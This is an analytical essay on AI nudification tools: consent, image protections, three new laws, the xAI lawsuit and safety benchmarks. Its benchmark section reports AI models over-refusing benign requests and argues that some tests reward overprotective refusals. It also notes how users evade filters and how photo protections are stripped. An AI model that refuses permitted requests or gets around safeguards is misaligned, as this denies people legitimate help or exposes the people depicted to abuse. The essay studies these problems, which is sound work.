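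The data end in December 2024. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. That July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The ban also stopped people from sharing models of themselves, and it couldn't remove files that people had already downloaded.

### What subjects can do for themselves

People who fear misuse have a few tools that don't depend on the company that made the picture. For example, StopNCII.org, run by a British charity, lets people create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device, and participating platforms then look for matching uploads. The image stays private, but the subject must already have a copy, and an abuser can generate a new picture with a different fingerprint.

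Likeness detection searches for a face instead of a particular file, so it can find pictures the subject has never seen. In October 2025 YouTube began offering it to creators in its partner programme, who can review videos that appear to show an AI-generated version of their face and ask for removal. To enrol, creators must submit a government identity document and a video selfie, so the tool has the same privacy problems and mismatches as other identity checks.

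Subjects can also alter a photo before posting it to make it harder for software to edit. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) slightly changes the pixels to disrupt an editing model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the new picture draws on each part of the original. The changes spread attention so widely that the model can't pick out the face or body it needs. The person protecting the photo doesn't have to know what edit someone will request.

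The researchers tested VETO on 300 editing tasks with photorealistic pictures of invented people. The open model FLUX.2 successfully completed 81% of the edits on unprotected pictures and 3.33% on protected ones, although the protection changed no colour value by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. VETO also worked on several modified versions of FLUX.2. A second editor, FIBO-Edit, was harder to disrupt. Reducing its success rate from 58% to 10% required changes to the picture that were three times as large.

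Cropping a protected photo or saving it as a compressed JPEG can undo much of the protection. Grebe and colleagues made a sturdier version, but after compression and resizing, roughly what a social network does to an upload, edits still succeeded at 55% of the rate for unprotected photos. Software designed to remove such changes from a picture weakened the protection even more. The method also requires access to the editor's inner workings, so these results don't show that it would stop a closed service such as Grok.

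A protected photo is equally hard for everyone to edit, including a friend whom the subject has asked for help. She can give that friend the unprotected original, so the protection works as a crude form of permission that she controls. But this control fails if someone she wouldn't permit, such as a former partner, already has the original.

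## Three laws that treat consent differently

Altering a photo before posting it doesn't help a woman whose former partner already has the original, and a company's consent check doesn't apply to a model he runs on his own computer. The law can still penalise him or whoever supplied the tool. Minnesota, England and Wales, and the European Union all brought new rules on such images into force in 2026. The outcry over Grok's edits on X added to the urgency. The three laws differ most in how they treat the subject's consent.

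| Question | Minnesota | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What act does the law regulate? | Letting users "nudify" pictures of real people, or doing it for them | Creating an intimate image of another adult, or requesting one | Supplying or using an AI system that makes intimate or sexual material of a real person |
| Who is liable? | Whoever owns or controls the tool, and anyone who advertises it | The person who creates or requests the image | The system's provider or deployer |
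| Must consent be missing? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who must establish consent? | Nobody, because it makes no difference | Prosecutors must prove that it was missing and that the defendant did not reasonably believe in it | The ban does not say, but a provider may need safeguards against non-consensual output |
| What counts as intimate? | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast | Exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, including in underwear, sexual acts and use of the toilet | "Intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities" |

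### What Minnesota's law prohibits

The governor signed the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. The law defines "nudifying" a picture or video as altering or generating it so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the part belongs to that person.

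The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users do this with it, or doing it on their behalf. The state can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. A user who asks for the picture does not violate this law.

Critics are right that the statute applies even if the subject consented to the picture, since the word "consent" does not appear in it. Legislators had other models, including the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026), a separate criminal bill with the same definition of "nudify". As introduced, it would punish only someone who knew, or had reason to know, that the subject did not consent. Texas also made consent relevant in a 2025 law. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay,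 2026) explains that the owner of a Texas site or app is liable if they knew the subject had not consented, or if they fail to remove the picture promptly after a complaint.

Minnesota exempts only tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement. A woman's former partner who is good with Photoshop can therefore edit a photo to make her appear naked without putting the software's maker in breach, but an app's owner may owe the state half a million dollars if a trans woman taps a button to preview her own chest.

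### Which parts of the body count

Minnesota took its list of intimate parts from its sexual assault law. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) define them as the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". A broad list makes sense in a law about touching, since touching someone's inner thigh can be an assault whatever they are wearing, but in a law about pictures it includes skin that people show at swimming pools.

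The state's civil law on sharing private sexual images already had a narrower definition. In the version published in Justia's *2016 Minnesota Statutes* (2016), it covered the genitals, pubic area and anus, and the nipple only "if the individual is female". The new law doesn't make that distinction, so it also covers every man's chest, but nobody has to decide whether a non-binary person's chest is female, as Meta's reviewers did.

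The statute doesn't specify whether the body part must be bare, but it probably has to be at least partly visible. If a clothed breast counted as "depicted", a photo of a woman in a shirt would already depict her breasts, and removing the shirt wouldn't depict anything new.

The state has defended the breadth of the list in court. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) compares a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully dressed person whom software depicts in one. Only the second picture would fall under the ban, because that person did not choose to show those parts of the body in it. On this reading, Google's try-on tool could break the law by replacing a man's trousers with shorts and generating his inner thighs.

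The swimmer example explains the harm well, and it resembles de Ruiter's argument about deepfakes. But in that example, whether there is harm depends on the person's choice, which makes no difference under the statute, even when a man chooses to show his thighs by uploading his own photo to try on shorts.

### The case for banning the tool

Three women testified to a Minnesota House committee in February 2026 after a man they knew and trusted nudified pictures of them. Jessica Guistolise said he took a family photo from her private Facebook account and also made pornographic images and videos of more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley said she missed two months of work and went into debt while trying to recover and to help identify and notify the other women. Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and she stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures were.

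A law against publication may come too late, because a subject has to discover a picture before she can ask anyone to remove it. The anti-violence organisation RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who made the images. RAINN also cited a study in which fewer than half of "nudify" apps asked users whether the subject had consented.

The Attorney General's Office argued that the injury to a person's dignity happens when the tool makes the picture, before anyone shares it. Kirkpatrick holds a similar view. The office compared distribution laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. With a ban on the tool, the state also doesn't have to prove anything about consent in millions of separate cases.

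Only one member of the House voted against the bill, and the Senate passed it unanimously. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group that often defends free speech, expressed support for the bill in *HF 1606* (2026), though its summary describes the target as "non-consensual" deepfakes, which is narrower than the statute.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. The company accepted that the state may ban people from distributing AI-made nudes of others without their consent. According to Levy and Ortutay, it objected that this law also covers images to which the subject consented, and even images that the subject created. It said that the list of intimate parts was too broad and that a company making honest efforts to prevent such pictures had no protection if a user got past them. It also complained that the law had no exceptions for medical,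 artistic, political or scientific value.

Much depends on how strictly a court examines Minnesota's law. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content must normally pass *strict scrutiny*, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. A content-neutral law faces *intermediate scrutiny*, which means it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. xAI argues that the law restricts content because its ban is defined by what a picture shows. Minnesota replies that the law regulates what a tool can do, and that users may still make the same pictures in other ways.

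That reply is weakest on consensual images. The Attorney General's Office argued that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one, and that "the end result is the same". It isn't the same for a trans woman who wants to see herself with breasts before surgery, or for a woman deciding on breast reconstruction after cancer, because a camera can show only the body she has now.

Masnick (2026) argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, published on Techdirt, that Minnesota already had an example of how to write a valid law. In 2020 the state's supreme court applied strict scrutiny and upheld an earlier statute against distributing private sexual images, relying on several limits in the text. The offender had to act intentionally and without consent, the image had to be private, and seven exemptions protected uses such as medical treatment, journalism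 and research. The 2026 law has none of these limits except an exemption for skilled work.

Masnick's criticism also shows that the state's brief overstates the 2020 decision. The brief cites it as authority that non-consensual sexual images have no constitutional protection, but in the passages Masnick quotes, the court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech. The court upheld the earlier law because the law was narrow.

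Masnick calls the new statute "pretty clearly unconstitutional", but the case is less certain than that. xAI is challenging the law as a whole, so it has to show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the valid ones. Minnesota points out that the company gave no figures for lawful pictures but acknowledged more than 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in 2026 alone. The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of children, but Masnick notes that other laws already prohibit them and that nothing in this one is limited to minors.

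Because Minnesota's law has no defence for careful companies, a service with effective filters could still face large penalties. If its filters matched Sora's 98.4% success rate and it received 1,000 requests for prohibited pictures, 16 pictures would get through, and the maximum penalty would be $8 million. A court might decide that a company doesn't "allow" what its filters are meant to stop, but that isn't written in the statute.

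### The court's refusal and the pause on appeal

The district judge, Donovan Frank, refused a temporary order against the law on 31 July and a longer one on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would not have waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state.

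The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. He called those questions "complex" and left them for later in the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department had by then filed in support of xAI. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had changed Grok for Minnesota users before the September ruling.

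On 9 September, Frank refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). The company then asked the federal appeals court, which put the law on hold on 2 October (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). The hold lasts while the appeal proceeds. The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it's impossible to tell whether the appeals judges doubted the law itself or only Frank's view of the delay.

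### England and Wales: what the defendant believed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, both in force since February 2026. The first is intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult, meaning a fake that looks like a photo or film. The second is intentionally requesting such an image. Both offences apply only if the subject did not consent and the defendant did not reasonably believe that they had.

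The second offence covers AI use well. A user who asks Grok for a picture might argue that Grok created it, but he has plainly requested it. The request is an offence even if the system refuses.

*Reasonable belief* requires that the defendant actually believed the subject consented, and that the belief was reasonable. A vague hope that the subject might like the picture is not enough. English law on sexual offences judges whether a belief was reasonable by all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out. A manager who edits a creator's picture after a text from her phone confirms the plan would have good grounds for the belief, even if an impostor sent the text. Someone who found the photo on a stranger's profile and asked nobody would have no reasonable grounds.

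The same point applies to a partner who makes a nude preview of a trans woman's future body as a surprise. English law defines consent as agreeing by choice, with the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Even if he is right that she would be delighted, she can't have agreed to something she knows nothing about. He would need some earlier agreement on which to base a belief that she consented.

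Prosecutors have to prove both that the subject did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe the subject had. This protects people who made an honest and reasonable mistake, but it protects subjects who never agreed somewhat less. It also gives users a reason to ask first and keep a record of the answer.

The definition of an intimate image is narrower than Minnesota's in one respect and broader in another. It covers genitals, buttocks or breasts that are bare or covered only by underwear or transparent clothing. A bare inner thigh alone is not enough. The definition also includes sexual acts and using the toilet, so a picture can be intimate without showing any of those body parts. Whether an ordinary bikini counts is less certain, because a court would have to decide how far swimwear resembles the underwear mentioned in the statute.

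These offences are aimed at people who make or request pictures, so they don't easily cover a company that runs a general image tool. The company may not know that a particular subject exists, so it would be difficult to prove that it intentionally created an image of her. Its main duties come from the Online Safety Act, under which Ofcom is investigating X.

In December 2025 the British government also announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification apps, and in January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that the Crime and Policing Bill would include it. A ban on tools designed to undress people would cover an app advertised for that purpose, but it would be harder to apply to a general-purpose editor such as Grok. If the ban made no exception for consenting subjects, it would also bring English law closer to Minnesota's on this point.

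### The European Union's ban

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, prohibits a short list of practices outright. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that a new prohibition had joined the list on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reproduces the prohibition's wording in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies to audio as well as images and video, so it could cover a fake sexual recording made with a cloned voice. The material is prohibited without the subject's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that generation or manipulation. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover,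 whichever is higher.

This standard of consent is stricter than the English one. If the subject said nothing, the user does not have explicit consent, even if the user made a sincere and reasonable mistake about what the subject wanted. The requirement that consent be "specific" would also have helped Sarah White, who had not agreed to Lensa's topless portraits of her. If the pictures were realistic enough, the EU ban could apply to Lensa even though White was both user and subject. The English offences would not apply to her, because she had not made an image of another person.

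The law treats providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, differently from deployers, which use them. A provider breaks the ban if making such non-consensual material is the intended purpose of its system. It can also break the ban without intending this, but two further conditions then apply:

1. The system's design, training or functions make such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification.
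2. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system *for the purpose* of making the prohibited material. A clothing company does not break it if its image tool unexpectedly exposes a model's breast. The tool's provider might still be liable if such accidents are easy to reproduce and nothing prevents them.

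The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A man who uses AI at home to undress a former partner in a photo is therefore probably outside the ban. The company that supplied the tool may be covered, but any penalty for him would probably have to come from other laws. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to publish manipulated sexual images of someone without their consent if this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to punish a person who never publishes the image.

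The ban also doesn't treat an edit as "manipulation" if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. It therefore doesn't cover correcting the lighting in a nude photo, or the DignifAI pictures, since those edits added clothes.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The text does not prescribe a method, but safeguards must be reasonable and adequate, work reliably and account for foreseeable misuse. People predictably reword a request after a refusal, so a filter that blocks only the word "undress" would be a poor defence. A provider that ignored complaints would also have difficulty complying, since it must correct reported misuse.

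Nobody yet knows what failure rate the authorities will tolerate. A filter that blocks 98.4% of prohibited pictures might look reliable on a small service but much less reliable on one that receives a million requests for them, because 16,000 would get through. The EU would judge the safeguards as a whole, whereas Minnesota's law allows a penalty for each picture.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, argued for something like this approach while the EU was still negotiating. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) proposed liability only for systems without adequate safeguards, because no company can guarantee that users will never get round its restrictions. It also proposed that anyone who strips the protections from another developer's model should be responsible for the resulting system. This matters for downloadable models, because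 a person can spend about 15 minutes training an add-on that makes the model depict one individual. It's unclear whether such training counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the original provider could be protected from liability.

They also argued that the ban must not cover nudity when the subject has consented or when no real person appears, because a ban meant to protect people from sexualised violence shouldn't prohibit legitimate pictures. They wanted a precise definition of consent so that authorities could tell legitimate pictures from prohibited ones. The final text contains a definition close to the one they proposed.

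They also demanded that apps be required to get consent from any real person whose picture they edit, with exceptions for art and satire. The ban doesn't go that far. Such a rule would have covered the swastikas that users added to women's pictures, and DignifAI's sweaters. It would also have required a check before someone brightened a wedding group photo, and most companies would probably have just added a tick box.

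A provider can comply with the EU ban by verifying consent or by refusing all intimate pictures of real people. Refusal is cheaper and needs no face scans, and the ban imposes no fine for refusing a consensual image. The exemption for consensual images therefore keeps a trans woman's preview legal but gives companies no reason to offer her one.

The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. Guidelines under the AI Act help national authorities apply it, but they don't bind the courts. Until the Commission adopts a final version, the wording of the ban is the firmest guide on three practical matters. It prescribes no method for verifying consent. It has no separate exception for people who depict themselves, so they depend on their own consent. It also has no medical exception for images of adults, so a clinic needs its patient's explicit agreement.

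### Three users under the three laws

Suppose a trans adult wants to see how her own body might look after surgery, a clinic wants to show a patient the likely result of an operation, and a stranger wants to undress a woman in a photo he found online. The table assumes that the picture is realistic and shows intimate parts, and that the clinic's patient has agreed. Minnesota's law is on hold, so its column describes the law as written.

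| User | Minnesota | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans adult previewing her own body | The tool's owner is liable if the preview adds an intimate part that the photo did not show. **Uncertain** if the photo was already bare | No offence | Outside the ban if she gives explicit consent. **Uncertain** what proof the provider needs |
| Clinic | The same rule, with no medical exception. **Uncertain** whether a surgeon's control of the software counts as technical skill | No offence | Outside the ban with explicit consent. **Uncertain** how many previews one consent covers |
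| Stranger editing someone else's photo | The tool's owner is liable, and the stranger is not | The stranger commits an offence | The provider is liable if its safeguards are inadequate. The stranger is probably outside the ban |

How Minnesota's law applies to the trans adult may depend on the photo she uploads. If she is wearing a shirt in it, the preview adds a breast that the original did not show. If her chest is bare, the app's owner can argue that the original already depicted a "breast of a human being" and that the software only changed its shape. The law would then favour an app that asked her for a topless photo, which would be worse for her privacy if it leaked.

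She can't avoid the law by keeping the preview to herself, because a person is "identifiable" if they can recognise themselves in the image, even if nobody else could. A prominent label saying "simulation" might help, because it would make a reasonable person less likely to believe the body in the picture is hers. Minnesota made a similar argument about parody, but no court has applied that argument to a medical preview.

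The clinic faces the same difficulty if it starts from a clothed photo, and can make the same argument if it starts from a photo of the bare chest. Its surgeon might also rely on the exemption for skill if she shapes the preview herself, using her knowledge of what an operation can achieve. That argument would fail if a program produced the preview at the press of a button. Facial feminisation previews raise none of these problems because the list doesn't include any part of the face.

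The clinic's position is simpler in England, where the patient's agreement means there is no offence. A signed form or a note of the conversation would support the surgeon's belief that the patient consented if a dispute arose. The trans adult needs no evidence, because the offences concern images of *another* person. If she asks a friend to make the picture, her consent covers the friend.

Under the EU ban, a woman's detailed request for a picture of herself is good evidence of explicit consent, but the provider may need a face match with a liveness check to confirm that the request didn't come from someone else, such as a former partner. Software sold only to clinics could instead rely on staff who have met the patient. However, "specific" consent to one preview may not extend to every variation the surgeon tries. A clinic could describe the session in advance and ask again before showing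 a different operation.

The stranger is the easiest case morally, but the three laws treat him very differently. English law punishes him but has trouble reaching the company, while Minnesota's law punishes the company but has trouble reaching him. The EU ban also focuses on the company, but excuses it if its safeguards were good enough, in which case perhaps neither he nor the company has broken the ban. The woman might still have a claim under her own country's criminal or privacy law.

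Probably none of the three laws would cover a harasser who altered a clothed photo of a trans man to make him look like a woman in a dress, because the picture would show no exposed intimate part and no sexual act. As in the stranger's case, the man would not have consented, but in England and the EU consent matters only if a picture meets the definition of intimate content.

### The Take It Down Act

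The federal Take It Down Act, which became US law in 2025, applies at a later stage, making it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*, it has also required online platforms since 19 May 2026 to run a process for reporting and removing these images. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

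The Act does not apply to pictures their maker keeps private, so it would not have stopped the man who targeted the Minnesota women from making his collection. It also leaves the trans adult and the clinic free to make their previews. Its definition of intimate content is narrower than Minnesota's. It includes sexually explicit conduct and uncovered genitals, pubic areas, anuses and adult female nipples, but not inner thighs.

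To start the removal process, the subject, or someone acting for them, signs a request declaring a good-faith belief that the picture was published without consent. This is self-attestation by the subject rather than the user, and it suits an urgent complaint because a victim shouldn't have to prove that she never agreed. But if a trans woman posts a preview of her chest and a harasser files a false request in her name, the platform has two days to decide and a legal reason to remove the picture. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, and it gives her no procedure for getting the post back.

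## Taxonomies and tests that record user, subject and consent

Under the EU ban, a provider can avoid liability if its safeguards reliably prevent non-consensual images. To check this, a regulator needs test cases that record who asked for the image, who is in it and whether that person agreed. Evaluators usually label outputs with a *harm taxonomy*, a list of defined harm categories. Three recent taxonomies classify the damage or the type of content, but none records consent separately.

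### Where consent goes in a harm taxonomy

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reviewed research on online harms, mostly about deepfakes, and sorted the harms of generated likenesses into seven categories: reputational harm, sexual harm, child sexual abuse imagery, threats to security such as blackmail, misrepresentation of someone's culture or identity, misinformation, and illocutionary harm. Illocutionary harm means forcing people to say things they would rather not say, as when a woman must ask one platform after another to remove a picture.

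Lack of consent is part of the researchers' reason for studying likenesses, but it isn't one of the seven categories. They grouped harms by the kind of damage, not by how someone caused it. A label such as "reputational" shows a moderator what a victim may have lost. But if an evaluator files the former partner's edit under "sexual harm", that label doesn't explain why the same picture is acceptable when the trans woman makes it herself.

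Bariach and colleagues also separate making a picture from distributing it. They think most harms arise only when the picture is distributed, because the person who made it knows it is fake. Sexual images are an exception, since making one already uses the subject's identity for someone else's gratification.

Another of the researchers' distinctions works less well because it doesn't treat consent as context. They say some pictures harm only through context, such as a fake arrest of Donald Trump, which means little to a viewer who knows nothing about him. They contrast this with nudity, which they think could harm the person depicted whoever sees it. A viewer needs no background knowledge to recognise a naked body, but can't see whether the person agreed to the picture. For example, a trans woman's preview of her own chest is also nude, and she wanted it.

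The researchers also consider how a system obtained the likeness. A model that works from text alone can depict a particular woman only if it has learned her appearance, but a model that edits photos can depict her without this training because the user supplies her face. Removing her pictures from the training data would therefore not stop her former partner from uploading one, so any check on consent would have to happen at upload.

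The first full version of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, was released in December 2024. It tested chatbots' written answers for twelve hazards, including sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy, defamation and sexual content. It treated sexual content as a contextual hazard, meaning that it might be acceptable on some types of service, but this category didn't account for whether a person depicted had consented. An evaluator who used these categories to test an image editor would need to add the subject's consent.

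### 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a taxonomy to 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the rest came from two other public databases.

The researchers gave each incident up to three codes, for the harm to an individual child, the harm to a wider population, and the primary *failure mode*. The failure mode was the most immediate way in which the system, or the people building, running or using it, went wrong.

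The most common individual harms concerned representation, dignity and social identity (475 incidents), followed by psychological harm (409), autonomy (135), physical harm (85) and privacy (75). Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total.

| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Largest subtype |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed or governed the system | 779 | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
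| Misuse | 297 | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | Poor reliability (128) |
| Handling of private data | 59 | Leaks of private information |

Malicious use was the primary failure in only 100 of the 447 sexual incidents, so a developer who focused on detecting malicious users would fail to address much of the problem.

One worked example from Jiao and colleagues comes from Almendralejo in Spain, where in 2023 school students used a nudification app on ordinary photos of female classmates and shared the results. The researchers argue that controls on the user could not protect the girls, because they had never used the app. Parental controls on a girl's own phone, for instance, would have made no difference. The argument is slightly too strong, because a working age check might have kept the students who made the pictures out of the app, though it would not have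 stopped an adult with the same photos.

The researchers recommend that image tools verify the consent of the people depicted and restrict what they generate. For the girls in Almendralejo, only the restriction makes sense, because children can't consent to sexual images. Verifying consent is useful for adults, and for non-sexual pictures of a child if a parent can also consent.

The study cannot show how many children were in the girls' position, because it doesn't record whether the harmed child was the user, a person depicted or someone else. The researchers propose adding this. In their examples, they list the nude images of classmates under representation and dignity, but they list an AI art generator's nude images of a user, made from her childhood photos, under privacy. These codes don't show that other people uploaded the classmates' photos, whereas the user apparently uploaded her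 own.

Two people coded each incident and resolved their disagreements. On a sample of 150, their initial agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. The researchers call findings about failure modes provisional. They also warn that news reports cover sudden and shocking events more than slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, so a third of reported incidents may not represent a third of all harm to children.

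### When the speaker decides whether a word is harmful

A list of incidents contains only things that went wrong, so measuring how often a safeguard blocks something harmless requires a test that includes harmless cases. One of the clearest examples involves reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now use themselves, often with pride.

For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues selected tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur in a possibly harmless way, but an automated classifier had rated it highly toxic. In one, the writer wished for another queer coworker. The researchers turned 109 such tweets into templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged each text twice, once as if a member of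 the group named by the slur had written it and once as if an outsider had.

The annotators labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful when the writer belonged to the group and 82.4% when an outsider wrote the same words. They also agreed more often about insiders (83% of texts) than about outsiders (69.5%).

Language models handled the difference badly. When GPT-3.5 had no information about the writer, annotators had labeled as harmful only 18% of the insider texts it flagged. The researchers then told the models which group the writer belonged to. This helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 catch harmful texts by outsiders but improved their results for insiders only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, but even in the best result, from Llama 2, 60% of the flagged insider texts were harmless.

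Precision (the share of flags that are correct) was even lower when the text made clear that an insider had written it, for instance by saying "us", and never exceeded 19%. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use such clues, but the rarity of harmful texts could also explain the low precision. Their figures imply that only about 15 of these 464 texts were harmful. At that rate, most flags will be wrong even if a model flags a smaller share of the harmless texts. The same problem affects any filter for non-consensual edits.

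Six annotators can't represent all transgender and non-binary people, and developers have since replaced these models. The method is still useful for image edits because it varies who the person is and keeps the content the same. But some insiders' texts were harmful, often because the writer was using the slur against someone else. Similarly, being trans doesn't entitle someone to feminise another trans person's photo. A consent test therefore has to record the user's relationship to the particular subject as well as the user's group.

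### Tests that supply the context as a fact

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to questions for chatbots. It gives each of 450 harmful-looking queries a safe and an unsafe context, described in the terms of contextual integrity, for a total of 900 items. About 21 people judged each item, and context changed their judgements significantly (p < 0.0001). The models' answers often differed from people's judgements, especially when commercial models answered in safe contexts, where caution produces false refusals.

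Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page gives results for seven models from 2024 or earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority of human judges on 89.5% of items, and GPT-4o on 77.8%. If the right answer changed with the context in every pair, a model that ignored context would score 50%, so these models evidently used the context to some extent.

Scoring items individually can overstate a model's ability, though. GPT-4o got about 200 items wrong. If each error was in a different pair, the model handled only about 250 of the 450 queries (56%) correctly in both contexts. A test of whether a system can distinguish two situations should give credit only when the system gets both right.

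*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark that varies the user. Its 157 user profiles are based on medical conditions and criminal records. For example, a question about the dangerous dose of a sleeping pill is ordinary from most people but worrying from someone with depression. The benchmark contains 1,507 instructions that are harmful for the user described and 429 that are benign. The researchers made the benign ones by pairing harmful instructions with a general profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record.

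The 18 models refused only 18.6% of the harmful instructions on average, and fulfilled 81.6% of the benign ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of the harmful instructions and fulfilling 69.5% of the benign ones. It already had information about the user, but it did better when the researchers first asked it to work out what it should avoid for that user, refusing 83.5% and fulfilling 74.6%.

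In and colleagues combine the two results into an overall score using their harmonic mean, which can hide which kind of mistake a model makes more often. A model that refuses 90% of harmful instructions and fulfils 60% of benign ones would score 72, as would a model that refuses 60% and fulfils 90%. If both were image editors, the first would refuse many people who wanted pictures of themselves, while the second would produce many images that violate their subjects.

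Their definition of safety could also reward overprotective refusals. In one example, a model should refuse to help a person with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita. An evaluator who added a profile for gender dysphoria might decide that a trans woman is too vulnerable to see a feminised selfie, and the test would then count refusing her as a success. Her dysphoria may be a reason to advise or warn her, but not to refuse, since she is an adult asking for a picture of herself.

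CASE-Bench describes the situation and U-SafeBench supplies the profile, and the model doesn't have to check whether either is true. Both benchmarks therefore measure how well a model uses accurate information. Judging consent requires this ability, but neither benchmark tests how a service would get that information.

### Tests in which the user only claims a purpose

In the newer *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) have the user explain the context. They used 398 harmful-looking queries, with harmless purposes adapted from CASE-Bench. In their example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models and measured how much each model provided of the harmless information the user needed.

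In their first answers, the models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of it. They supplied 25.1% to 72.1% when the query included the purpose from the start, and 37.0% to 75.2% after explanations during a conversation. Explaining the purpose worked much better than complaining about the refusal, but it also increased potentially harmful content. On a five-point scale, the average score for each conversation's worst answer rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

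Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out users who lie, so the stated purpose was always true in this test. The model had no way to check it, since an impostor could type the same explanation as a marketing student. The results therefore show that an honest explanation can reduce false refusals, but not how often a false one would succeed.

A claim of authority that a model can't verify can also make it more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused significantly more often when prompts began with such claims, although the effect was much weaker in German than in French. If image editors behaved the same way, a surgeon who explained that she was preparing for an operation might be refused more often than one who gave no reason.

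Ren's pilot comes closest to a matched test of consent to the use of a likeness. It kept the photo and the request fixed and varied the permission record across six states: granted, missing, refused, limited to another purpose, withdrawn, and replaced by the requester's claim that the subject had agreed verbally. The system received the first five as facts and the sixth only as a claim. Ren counted wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

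Without an explicit rule, the systems wrote the requested advertising material in 5 of 15 runs when there was a verbal claim of consent and in 4 of 15 when there was no record of consent. They never wrote it when the subject had refused or withdrawn permission. With so few runs, the difference between 5 and 4 is too small to be meaningful, but a recorded refusal had a much clearer effect than missing consent.

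The systems also responded differently when permission was uncertain. Ren's rule allowed them to ask for verification, and ChatGPT did so in 23 of 24 runs. Gemini, Qwen and Kimi usually blocked the request and asked for verification in 5 to 7 of 24 runs. Both responses protect a subject who hasn't agreed, but only a request for verification gives a subject who has agreed a way to get the picture.

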